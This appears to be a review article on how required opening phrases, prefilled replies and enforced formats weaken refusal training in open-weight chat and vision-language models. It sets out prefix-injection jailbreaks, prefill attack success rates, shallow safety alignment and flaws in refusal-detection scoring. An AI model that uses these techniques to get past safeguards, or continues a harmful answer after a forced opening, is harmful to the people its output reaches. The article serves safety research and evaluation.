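# Required opening phrases and the weakening of refusals in open-weight multimodal chat models

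## What a required opening phrase is and how chat models refuse

A required opening phrase is a set of words that a user tells a chat model to begin its reply with. Someone who runs a cookery site might ask for a lentil soup recipe and add that the reply must start with "Tonight's soup takes forty minutes." The model will usually comply, which saves the site's owner some editing. The outcome is harder to predict when a user attaches the same kind of instruction to a request that the model would normally refuse. Some models still refuse, while others produce the phrase and go on to give an answer that they would not have given without it. This happens because a chat model only ever adds the next piece of text to what is already there, and it produces a refusal in the same way.

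### Tokens, turns and the start of a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If $x$ stands for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

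$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the reply tokens before it, so the first few words affect everything that follows. The formula is the same whether the model or a person wrote those earlier tokens. If a person typed "Tonight's soup" at the start of the reply, the model would compute the next token exactly as if it had produced those words itself.

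A chat model also receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used library for running open models, describes how software converts a list of messages into this sequence. Each message has a role: "system" for general directives, usually at the start, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. A chat template, which comes with the model, inserts control tokens that mark where messages begin and end. Templates differ even between chat models built from the same base model, and using the wrong markers makes a model perform much worse. Most templates also add a marker that opens the assistant's turn before generation starts. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

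In the soup example, the user's turn contains both the request and the demand for an opening phrase. The reply begins after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and at that point the model can still either comply or refuse.

### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, so that it continues any text it is given. They turn it into a chat model by training it further on text formatted as messages, and then train it to refuse certain requests. The usual method, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes for models such as GPT-4 and Claude, uses human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. People or models rate candidate replies, and the training makes the better-rated kind more probable. For a request to help with a crime, the better-rated reply is a refusal. Wei and colleagues call everything that a model's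 developers have trained it to avoid "restricted behaviours", which can include spreading misinformation and leaking personal information.

Safety training shifts a model's token probabilities rather than adding a separate checking step. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that this training often teaches a model to give refusal tokens a high probability immediately after a harmful prompt. A model's refusal opener is the word or words with which it usually begins a refusal, such as "I'm sorry".

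When a chat model starts a reply with words typical of a refusal, it tends to go on to refuse. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of this in a defence that inserts learned vectors into a reply as the model generates it. When the next token after an insertion was "I" or "As", the model often went on to refuse, whether or not the request was harmful. This is weak evidence about the first word of an ordinary reply, because it was a side observation made after an artificial interruption. It does show that the opening of a sentence can lead a model to over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request.

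A required opening phrase takes the place of the words that would otherwise begin a refusal. Researchers attribute the resulting weakening of refusals partly to competing objectives, a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. They also attribute it partly to shallow safety alignment, which is safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

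### How an image enters the conversation

A vision-language model is a chat model that takes images and text as input and replies in text. For example, the soup owner could send a photograph of the ingredients with the request.

1. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes one patch of it.
2. A projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Inside the model every token is a list of numbers, its embedding, and the projector's output has the same length.
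3. The language model processes the converted patches together with the embeddings of the text and generates a reply, one token at a time.

The projector can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the early open model LLaVA, used a single trainable matrix $W$ to convert image features $Z_v$ into visual tokens $H_v = W Z_v$. Newer designs are more complex. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, which ranges from 2 to 235 billion parameters, a small two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also feeds features from several encoder layers into matching layers of the language model, which preserves more visual detail.

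An image lengthens the language model's prompt. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, puts patch vectors into the context just as it does the embedding of any other token. In the formula above, the prompt $x$ now has an image part and a text part, and the rest is unchanged. The reply still consists of text tokens, and safety training still shapes the probability distribution for its first word. A forced opening therefore acts on the same part of the system with or without an image.

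Images change what safety training has to cover, because part or all of a request can arrive as pixels, leaving the accompanying text looking innocent. The language model may also have changed. Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained the encoder alone and then trained all three parts together on questions about images, so the finished system's language model is no longer the text model they started with. How well a text-only Qwen model keeps refusing is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the vision-language version does.

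### Instructed, prefilled and software-enforced openings

A required opening phrase is any fixed string that a model's reply is made to start with, whatever the method. The methods differ in who controls them and how much freedom they leave the model.

| Route | Who controls it | Can the model decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed opening: a request in the prompt | Anyone who can write to the model | Yes. It can omit the phrase, refuse at once, or produce the phrase and then refuse |
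| Prefilled opening: text placed in the assistant's turn | Whoever runs the model, or a customer whose provider permits it | It cannot avoid the phrase, but it can refuse afterwards |
| Software-enforced format: a limit on which tokens the software may pick | Whoever runs the generating software, or a customer who uses a provider's feature for it | Only if the format has room for a refusal, or the provider lets a refusal override it |

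An instructed opening changes only $x$. The model still generates the first token of the reply, which can still be the start of a refusal, with a probability that depends on the training and the prompt. A model can follow an instruction about how to begin without agreeing to the request. In a harmless example from Hugging Face, a system message tells a small chat model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply opens with "Matey", as instructed, then explains that people cannot eat helicopters.

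Wei and colleagues introduced the name "prefix injection" for the hostile use of an instructed opening, in which a prompt asks for a harmless-looking prefix that makes a refusal improbable. Their attacker types into a chat interface and cannot alter the message history, so cannot prefill the opening. Other sources use "prefix" more loosely. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a manual page for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many providers' models, uses it to mean prefilled openings.

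With a prefilled opening of $k$ tokens, someone writes tokens 1 to $k$ into the assistant's turn, and the model generates from token $k+1$, conditioned on the prompt and the prefilled tokens. Hugging Face gives the example of a user who asks for an answer in JSON, a standard text format for data. The developer starts the assistant's message with an opening brace and the field "name", and the software removes the marker that would have ended the message, so the model continues the unfinished line. The model therefore cannot choose to open with a refusal, but it can still refuse in a later sentence. Tang and colleagues observed vision-language models that began a harmful answer and refused only towards the end.

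Some models write out their reasoning in a separate block before they answer. Prefilling the answer field closes that block before generation starts, so the model adds no reasoning of its own to it. An instructed opening leaves the block in place. Comparing the two methods on a reasoning model therefore varies both who writes the opening words and whether the model can reason before it answers.

Software can enforce a format at every token through constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes. A developer supplies a schema describing the fields the output must contain, and software converts it into a grammar. After each token, the software determines which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For instance, once a reply has begun with a brace and the first letters of a field name, the model cannot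 produce a second opening brace. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, its August 2024 model reached 93 per cent compliance through training alone and 100 per cent with constrained decoding added.

A JSON reply has to begin with a brace or a similar character, so enforcing a schema usually forces the first character or two of the reply. Enforcement alone would rule out an ordinary refusal, since "I'm sorry" is not valid JSON. The large hosted services make exceptions for refusals. OpenAI returns them in a separate field, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that a refusal message takes precedence over the schema. Each provider chooses whether to make such exceptions. vLLM, a program for running open models on one's own machines, lets the operator confine the output to a list of choices, a text pattern, a schema or a grammar, according to its manual page *Structured Outputs*. If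 the list contains only "positive" and "negative", the reply will be one of those two words, whatever the question.

In practice, systems combine these routes. When a customer turns on enforced formats, Anthropic's system also adds an instruction about the expected format to the prompt. vLLM's manual recommends that operators add a similar instruction by hand because it tends to improve the results.

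### Ordinary uses of a fixed opening

Most people who fix the start of a reply want output that another program can read. OpenAI's examples include pulling tasks, owners and due dates out of meeting notes, and vLLM's include labelling the sentiment of a sentence. An opening line such as "Certainly, here is the list" would break the program that reads the output.

Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to developers as a way to skip preambles, enforce formats and keep a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature, and from the Claude 4.6 models onwards, a request whose last message is a partial assistant reply returns an error. Earlier Claude models still accept such requests, and LiteLLM lists DeepSeek's hosted chat model as supporting prefilling.

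Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now recommends replacing prefills with enforced schemas for data and plain instructions for most other purposes. For example, developers who want no preamble should ask for that in the prompt instead of controlling the opening from the assistant's turn. The guide also lists getting around unnecessary refusals as a former use of prefills. Anthropic's own assessment is that current Claude models are much better at refusing only when they should. A fixed opening is poor evidence of bad intent, because a developer who used one to get past an unnecessary refusal was doing mechanically the same thing as someone trying to get past a justified one, just with a different request.

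### What open weights change

An open-weight model is one whose parameters users can download and run themselves. The provider of a hosted service can screen prompts and replies, and it decides which controls customers get. Struppek and colleagues note that someone running a model locally can disable such filters and set the first tokens of the reply. The main remaining safeguard is then the refusal training in the parameters. People can also remove this training with some effort. For their experiments, Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available model whose refusals someone had already removed.

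A person who runs an open-weight model can write the opening of its reply directly, so has no need to ask for it. Struppek and colleagues found these prefilled openings effective against every model family they tested. Instructed openings still matter because many people use an open-weight model that someone else runs. A company may build one into a customer-service page or a homework helper, where the public can only type messages and perhaps attach a picture. Those users cannot prefill a reply or switch off a filter, but they can ask for an opening phrase. Whether the request succeeds depends on the model's training and on any filters the company has added.

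Open weights also help people test and repair models. On a hosted service, outsiders often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Researchers who run the model on their own machines can leave out the filters, send the same request with and without the phrase, and see the probability of each possible first word.

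## Why a fixed opening can displace a refusal

Competing objectives and shallow safety alignment are the two main explanations for why a fixed opening weakens refusals. They overlap, and later theoretical work has begun to connect them.

### Competing objectives

Pretraining rewards likely continuations of text, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards refusing certain requests. These aims are compatible on most prompts. According to Wei and colleagues, a user can make them conflict by writing a prompt that forces the model either to answer a harmful request or to respond in a way that pretraining and instruction training heavily penalised.

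A required opening phrase can displace a refusal in two steps. First, the model tends to produce the phrase, because the instruction itself looks harmless and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. The model then has to continue from that phrase. Wei and colleagues argue that refusals rarely follow a cheerful promise to help in pretraining text, so a model that has opened with such a promise gives a refusal a low probability.

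*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that larger models or more data probably would not remove the conflict between refusing a request and producing a likely continuation, because the conflict is part of the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, penalised drift from the base model and included a term for predicting pretraining text, so even during safety training the model was balancing refusals against likely continuations.

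### Openings compared on three models from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests. They took half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other half from requests Anthropic had collected while trying to make a model misbehave. They sent each request to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023, and labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy. The table gives the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer.

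| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must begin with "Hello!" | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must begin with an agreeable sentence | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Rules against apologies and common refusal words | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Hello!" served as a neutral control. GPT-4 gave two harmful answers with the greeting and seven with the agreeable sentence, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one and nine. This suggests that obeying just any instruction about the opening is not enough to switch off refusals. It also fits the second step of the argument, since a model can still say "I'm sorry" right after "Hello!"

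The comparison is limited not only by the small number of requests but also because the agreeable sentence was much longer and more theatrical than "Hello!", so length or tone may account for some of the difference. Wei and colleagues describe a second weakness, "mismatched generalization", in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining and an unusual prompt falls outside it. A theatrical opening is a more unusual request than a greeting, so this weakness could also have contributed.

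Instructions can weaken refusals without supplying an opening. Rules against refusal wording got harmful answers from Claude v1.3, which gave none when asked to begin with the agreeable sentence. In one published example, Claude ignored the requested opening and began with an apology, but a single example cannot show how often that happened.

All three models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Because the models were closed, Wei and colleagues could not examine their training, and they describe their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect.

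*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals (also called over-refusals), provides some later support from open-weight models on harmless tasks. It compares prompts that insist on an answer with prompts that leave the model freer. On a task about offensive language, several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models refused more often under the freer wording, with Llama-2-13B refusing 74 per cent of the time. The wording made almost no difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Insisting on an answer is different from dictating its first words, so this supports the general idea of competition more than the specific case of openings.

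### Shallow safety alignment

The idea of shallow safety alignment comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. To measure how far into a reply safety training reaches, they compared a safety-trained chat model with the base model it came from, one position at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution is from another. At position $k$ of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ it is

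$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the reply before position $k$, and the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to $v$. If both models assign the same probability to every token, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. The divergence grows when the chat model assigns high probability to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. For example, with a vocabulary of only two tokens, if the chat model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the chat model assigns 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model assigns 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 0.005.

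A chat model mostly refuses harmful requests, so its own replies provide little evidence of how it would behave partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues therefore took 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety test set, and generated harmful answers with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They computed the divergence between each chat model and its base model at each position in those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so after a few words the chat model was predicting the next word much as its base model would.

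If that is right, supplying the first few words should be enough to get past the refusal training. Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of each harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. GPT-4, the judge model, scored the replies for harm on a five-point scale. The attack success rate below is the share of requests whose reply received the top score.

| Prefilled tokens | Attack success rate |
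|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Without a prefill, the rate was close to zero. Most of the rise came with the first five tokens, and the next 35 added about 15 percentage points. But these tokens came from actual harmful answers to each request, so 40 of them may already contain part of the answer, whereas a fixed phrase such as "Certainly, here is the list" contains none of it. The figures are therefore a better measure of how deep the safety training goes than of the effect of a required phrase.

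Even after 40 prefilled tokens, 43 per cent of replies did not receive the top harm score. Some of these may have returned to a refusal and others may have been weak answers, but the rate alone does not distinguish between them.

### A refusing opening on a base model

Qi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, prefilling refusals on base models that had received no safety training. Without a prefill, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests and base Gemma-7B on 85.4 per cent. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent.

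Base models have no trained refusal behaviour, so they were continuing the apology as they had learned to from ordinary text. The exact words also mattered. After "I apologize" alone, about 14 per cent of replies from each model were still harmful, presumably because an apology can lead to something other than a refusal.

This gives safety training a shortcut, since it only has to make the model likely to begin with a refusal opener, and the base model's existing tendencies will produce the rest of the refusal. Chat models' refusals do begin with very few phrases. In the same study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of the harmful requests. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the same model's refusals on a set of 50 harmful requests. All of them began with "I", and 96 per cent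 began with "I cannot fulfill". Newer open-weight models are similar. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), "I" opens most refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, and "I" or "As" opens most of those by Qwen3-8B, while almost no compliant answers from either model start that way.

Further training can also quickly undo the effect of safety training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six parameter updates. The probabilities of the first few tokens again changed the most.

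### Why training concentrates on the opening

Developers often train on whole refusals, yet the change stops after a few words. Qi and colleagues suggest that this comes from the examples models learn from. People who write model replies by hand have no reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning to penalize. Gu and colleagues add that training methods usually limit how far a model may move from its base, to keep it useful. Changing only a few early tokens is an easy way to stay within that limit.

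Another reason is that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues measured the probability that base models gave to each successive token of a prewritten refusal and a prewritten harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens of both kinds of reply and then stayed high. A base model will apparently continue either a refusal or a harmful answer once one has begun. This is the second step of the competing-objectives argument, this time measured in open models.

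A model learns less from tokens it already predicts with confidence, which helps to explain shallow alignment. Training adjusts a model's parameters along a gradient, which indicates how much a small change in each parameter would improve the result. Lyu and colleagues prove that when a base model already gives the next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities at that position is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Training on refusals therefore mostly changes how the model predicts their first words, which the base model did not expect.

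The proof covers two common training methods, imitating example replies and learning from pairs of better and worse replies. It assumes that the model is almost certain about later tokens, but Lyu and colleagues treat measured probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound is too loose to rule anything out, so they present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem does not show how strong it is in a real model.

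In experiments, further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary pairs of harmful requests and refusals did not solve the problem. When the start of a harmful answer was prefilled, the attack success rate was 75.3 per cent with 25 tokens and 84.3 per cent with 100.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback by a different route. Suppose that a scoring system gives each finished reply a harm score, and let $h_t$ be the score to expect once the first $t$ tokens are known. Position $t$ then contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

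$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\!\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$. The covariance measures whether choosing one token over another is associated with more or less expected harm. If the first few words already determine how harmful the reply will be, $h_t$ is the same for every possible next token, so the covariance is zero and the position adds nothing to the training signal. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them.

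This explanation depends on the early part of each reply the model produces during training determining whether the reply is harmful. Part of the analysis also treats the parameters for different positions as separate, but a real network uses the same parameters at every position, so a change made for the first word can affect later ones.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general explanation, in which early tokens receive stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them. This would apply to any training on sequences, not just safety training.

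Not every training method produces shallow alignment. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for models that reason before they answer. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety data, but stayed low on general data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation and then a token that records its decision. The divergence spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Both results come from the methods' developers. A high divergence also shows only that training changed the probabilities at a position, not that the model would refuse from there.

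### A two-step calculation

The two explanations fit together if producing the phrase and answering after it have separate probabilities. Suppose that a model receives a harmful request together with an instructed opening. Let $a$ be the probability that it produces the opening, $c$ the probability that it answers after producing it, and $r$ the probability that it answers without producing it. The overall answer rate is

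$$\text{answer rate} = a \cdot c + (1-a) \cdot r$$

Competition between instructions and refusal training affects $a$. Both explanations apply to $c$, because a refusal is an unlikely way to continue an agreeable sentence, and shallow safety training has done little to make it more likely.

As an invented example, suppose the model produces the required phrase with probability $a = 0.6$, answers with probability $c = 0.7$ after producing it, and answers with probability $r = 0.05$ otherwise. The overall answer rate is then $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44$. Prefilling the phrase sets $a$ to 1, which raises the answer rate to 0.70.

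Suppose the developers train the model to refuse even after the phrase, which cuts $c$ to 0.1. The rate falls to $0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08$ for the instructed opening and to 0.10 for the prefilled one. They could instead train the model to ignore the instruction when the request is harmful, which cuts $a$ to 0.05 and leaves $c$ unchanged.

| Invented model | $a$ | $c$ | $r$ | Instructed opening | Prefilled opening |
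|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Trained to refuse after the phrase | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Trained to ignore the instruction | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The two trained models would look equally safe in a test with instructed openings, even though a test with prefilled openings would show that one of them had not improved at all. The first and third models have the same prefill result but very different instructed-opening results. The instructed-opening result is the one that matters to someone running a homework helper where the public can only type messages. Prefill results, including those of Qi and colleagues, estimate something close to $c$ and don't measure how often a model would have produced the phrase itself.

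Qi and colleagues use similar arithmetic to show how a model can look safe without being robust. In their extreme case, a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, so the whole answer also has a probability of zero. But if someone supplies that token, the model completes the answer with certainty.

The 2023 results do not show how often GPT-4 produced the agreeable sentence, or how often it answered after doing so. With $r$ in the formula set to GPT-4's 3 per cent rate on plain requests, the model could have reached its 22 per cent rate by always producing the sentence and then answering about a fifth of the time, or by producing it about a fifth of the time and then nearly always answering. These two cases need different fixes. An evaluator can tell them apart by recording whether each reply contains the sentence.

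Even then, $c$ may differ between the two kinds of opening. The prompts differ, because only the instructed version includes the demand for the phrase. The requests differ too, because prefilling adds the phrase even where the model would not have written it. For example, half the requests in a test set might be mild, so that the model always writes the phrase and always answers. On the severe half, it might never write the phrase but answer 40 per cent of the time when the phrase is prefilled. The prefill test would then give 0.70 over the whole set, while every reply in which the model wrote the phrase itself would be an answer.

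### What the two explanations leave open

Neither explanation predicts how much a particular phrase will weaken a particular model's refusals. Token counts don't distinguish an opening that invites an answer from one of the same length that does not. Under the competing-objectives account, the two differ in how naturally a refusal could follow, but Wei and colleagues could not measure this because they had no access to the models' training text.

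An opening can also take on a meaning during training that its words do not have. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment with safety-training replies that gave reasons instead of an explicit refusal. Models trained on these replies with "Thank you for asking!" at the start of each one wrongly refused more harmless requests than models trained on the same replies without it. The models probably came to associate the phrase with refusing, although it is friendly and could introduce almost anything in ordinary text. Its wording and length in tokens give no reason to expect this effect.

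Lyu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B could abandon a refusal already under way when harmful text appeared later in the reply, so the position of the words is not decisive. Shallow alignment explains why the start of a reply is a weak point, but protecting the start would not solve this problem. Qi and colleagues' remedy, which trains a model to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, extends protection somewhat beyond the first words.

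Token probabilities also cannot show whether a model still represents a request as harmful while it continues the phrase. Testing that requires measuring the model's internal activations. The experiments behind both explanations used only text. When part of a request is an image, the model may be less likely to recognise it as something to refuse, which could change $a$, $c$ and $r$ at once.

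## How refusals and failures are counted

Researchers usually use software to identify refusals because they have thousands of replies to classify. Much of that software recognises a refusal by its first words, which a forced opening replaces. The attack success rate can therefore rise partly because the model's refusals have become harder to detect.

Researchers also mean different things by success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on their scoring software to determine what counted as harm.

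### Keyword matching

The method that needs the least computation searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the reply as a success for the attacker if it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version, in which a reply is a success if it has at least 10 characters, does not begin with an error or a block from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The low computation matters in a study with about 215,000 replies, but the method does not test whether the reply answers the request.

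The result also depends on which part of the reply the software searches. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, measured how often GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused in words. The software searched the first 20 characters of each output for 12 phrases, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the list covered these models' refusals.

This check could miss a refusal that follows a longer required opening. Suppose a model begins with the required sentence "Tonight's soup takes forty minutes." and then apologises that it can't share the recipe. The apology starts at the 37th character, but the software checks only the first 20 ("Tonight's soup takes"), so it records no refusal. Lee and colleagues were not testing required openings, and they used three judge models to calculate their attack success rates, so the problem does not affect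 their main results. It would affect any test of required openings that reused the check.

Searching the whole reply would find the late apology, but it would also count some compliant replies as refusals. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that a refusal phrase anywhere in the text makes the reply count as a refusal, even if the harmful content has already appeared. A complete recipe that ends "I'm sorry to say this soup doesn't freeze well" would also count as a refusal.

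*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared searching the first 100 tokens of a reply with searching the full reply, using 42 models whose refusals researchers had tried to remove. Over the first 100 tokens, keyword matching and a judge model called WildGuard gave average refusal rates within half a percentage point of each other. For individual models, the two rates differed by 7 points on average, with keyword matching sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Over full replies, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because it matched phrases that came after the first 100 tokens.

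### Judge models and graded scores

A judge model processes the whole reply alongside the request, so it can in principle detect a refusal wherever it appears. Some researchers combine this method with keyword matching. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten vision-language models, used keyword matching to sort the replies used to find safety-related neurons, then used GPT-4o to recheck those marked as compliant. The recheck would catch a refusal that follows a required opening, but it would miss an answer that follows an apology because it doesn't cover replies marked as refusals. GPT-4o labelled every reply for the study's published refusal rates.

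The count depends on the judge's instructions. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instructed GPT-4 to mark an attack as unsuccessful if the reply was incoherent, was evasive or did not address the question, even if it contained no refusal phrase. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, gave GPT-5.4-mini a much broader rule that counted vague answers and any expression of willingness to comply as harmful. An agreeable opening dictated by the tester could meet that standard by itself. When the opening is prefilled, evaluators can reduce this problem by removing it before they score the reply.

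Judges make mistakes as well. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people rated a sample of 300 replies and agreed on whether a reply gave meaningful help in 89 per cent of cases. The judge, Llama Guard 3, matched their shared verdict on 92 of the 97 replies available for comparison. It labelled the other five harmful, though both people considered them safe.

Some judges grade replies for harm or usefulness instead of giving a yes or no. UniSAFE uses 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless reply, 2 for moderate risk and 3 for high risk. These grades separate a refusal from a harmless failure to answer, which an attack success rate cannot do. On UniSAFE's image-to-text task, the open model Show-o had an attack success rate of 0.0 per cent and an average grade of 1.00, which means its replies were harmless but were not refusals.

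A usefulness grade measures how much the reply would help someone carry out the request. It can distinguish a workable answer from a confident but wrong one, which matters when a forced opening makes a model sound more helpful than it is. Researchers have to choose a cutoff to turn grades into a rate. On one set of replies graded from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent when they counted grades of 3 or higher as successes and 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s. Qi and colleagues counted only the top score in their prefill results, so a lower cutoff could only have raised their rates.

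### Five outcomes and an invented test

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse all requests for recipes. A tester sends it 100 recipe requests, each with the instruction to begin its reply with the soup sentence. The table sorts the invented replies into five outcomes and shows which scoring rules would count each outcome as a failure of the refusal training.

| Outcome | Replies | No refusal phrase in first 20 characters | No refusal phrase anywhere | Judge finds a recipe |
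|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal despite the instruction | 30 | – | – | – |
| Required opening, then a refusal | 25 | Failure | – | – |
| Required opening, then empty content | 20 | Failure | Failure | – |
| Refusal, then a recipe | 5 | – | – | Failure |
| Required opening, then a full recipe | 20 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| **Failure rate** | 100 | **65%** | **40%** | **25%** |

The 20-character check gives a rate of 65 per cent, but 45 of the 65 replies it counts contain no recipe, and it misses the five recipes that follow an apology. A judge that also counted willingness might add the 20 empty replies to the 25 recipes, giving 45 per cent. A strict usefulness rule would give 10 per cent if only 10 of the 25 recipes were complete enough to cook from.

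The choice of rule also changes how much harm the opening seems to do. If the same requests without the instruction had produced 90 immediate refusals and 10 full recipes, all three rules in the table would give a failure rate of 10 per cent. Adding the instruction would then appear to raise that rate by 55 percentage points under the 20-character check, but by only 15 under the judge's rule.

Two rules can produce the same rate by counting different replies. If the test had produced as many empty replies as recipes that followed an apology, the whole-reply search and the judge would have given the same total but classified every reply in those two groups differently.

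### How far scoring rules disagree in practice

Li, Tang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two counting rules for forced openings. They prefilled the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to each of 330 requests and let a small model with ordinary safety training continue. The attack success rate was 91.9 per cent by keyword matching and 64.2 per cent by the judge, so at least 27 per cent of the replies contained no recognised refusal but were not counted as harmful. The researchers note that small models sometimes produce unrelated or incoherent text, which would explain such replies. After they added regular safety checks to the model's training, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent by keyword matching (a drop of 81 points) and 7.5 per cent by the judge (a drop of 57 points).

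Keyword matching can also give a lower rate than the judge. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* tested a different kind of attack on Qwen3 with 520 requests, and keyword matching gave 38.7 per cent while the judge gave 72.7 per cent. There is therefore no standard way to convert a keyword rate into a judge rate.

Wan and colleagues applied eight scoring rules to 1,040 replies from two Llama models under an attack that adds optimised text to the prompt. All eight agreed on 928 replies, mostly refusals. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled harmful, so the rules disagreed most where the answer mattered. They could also change the comparison between models:

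| Scoring method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies, missed many answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, because it examined the reply without the request. The human labels came from one of the researchers, so they are a useful reference but not definitive.

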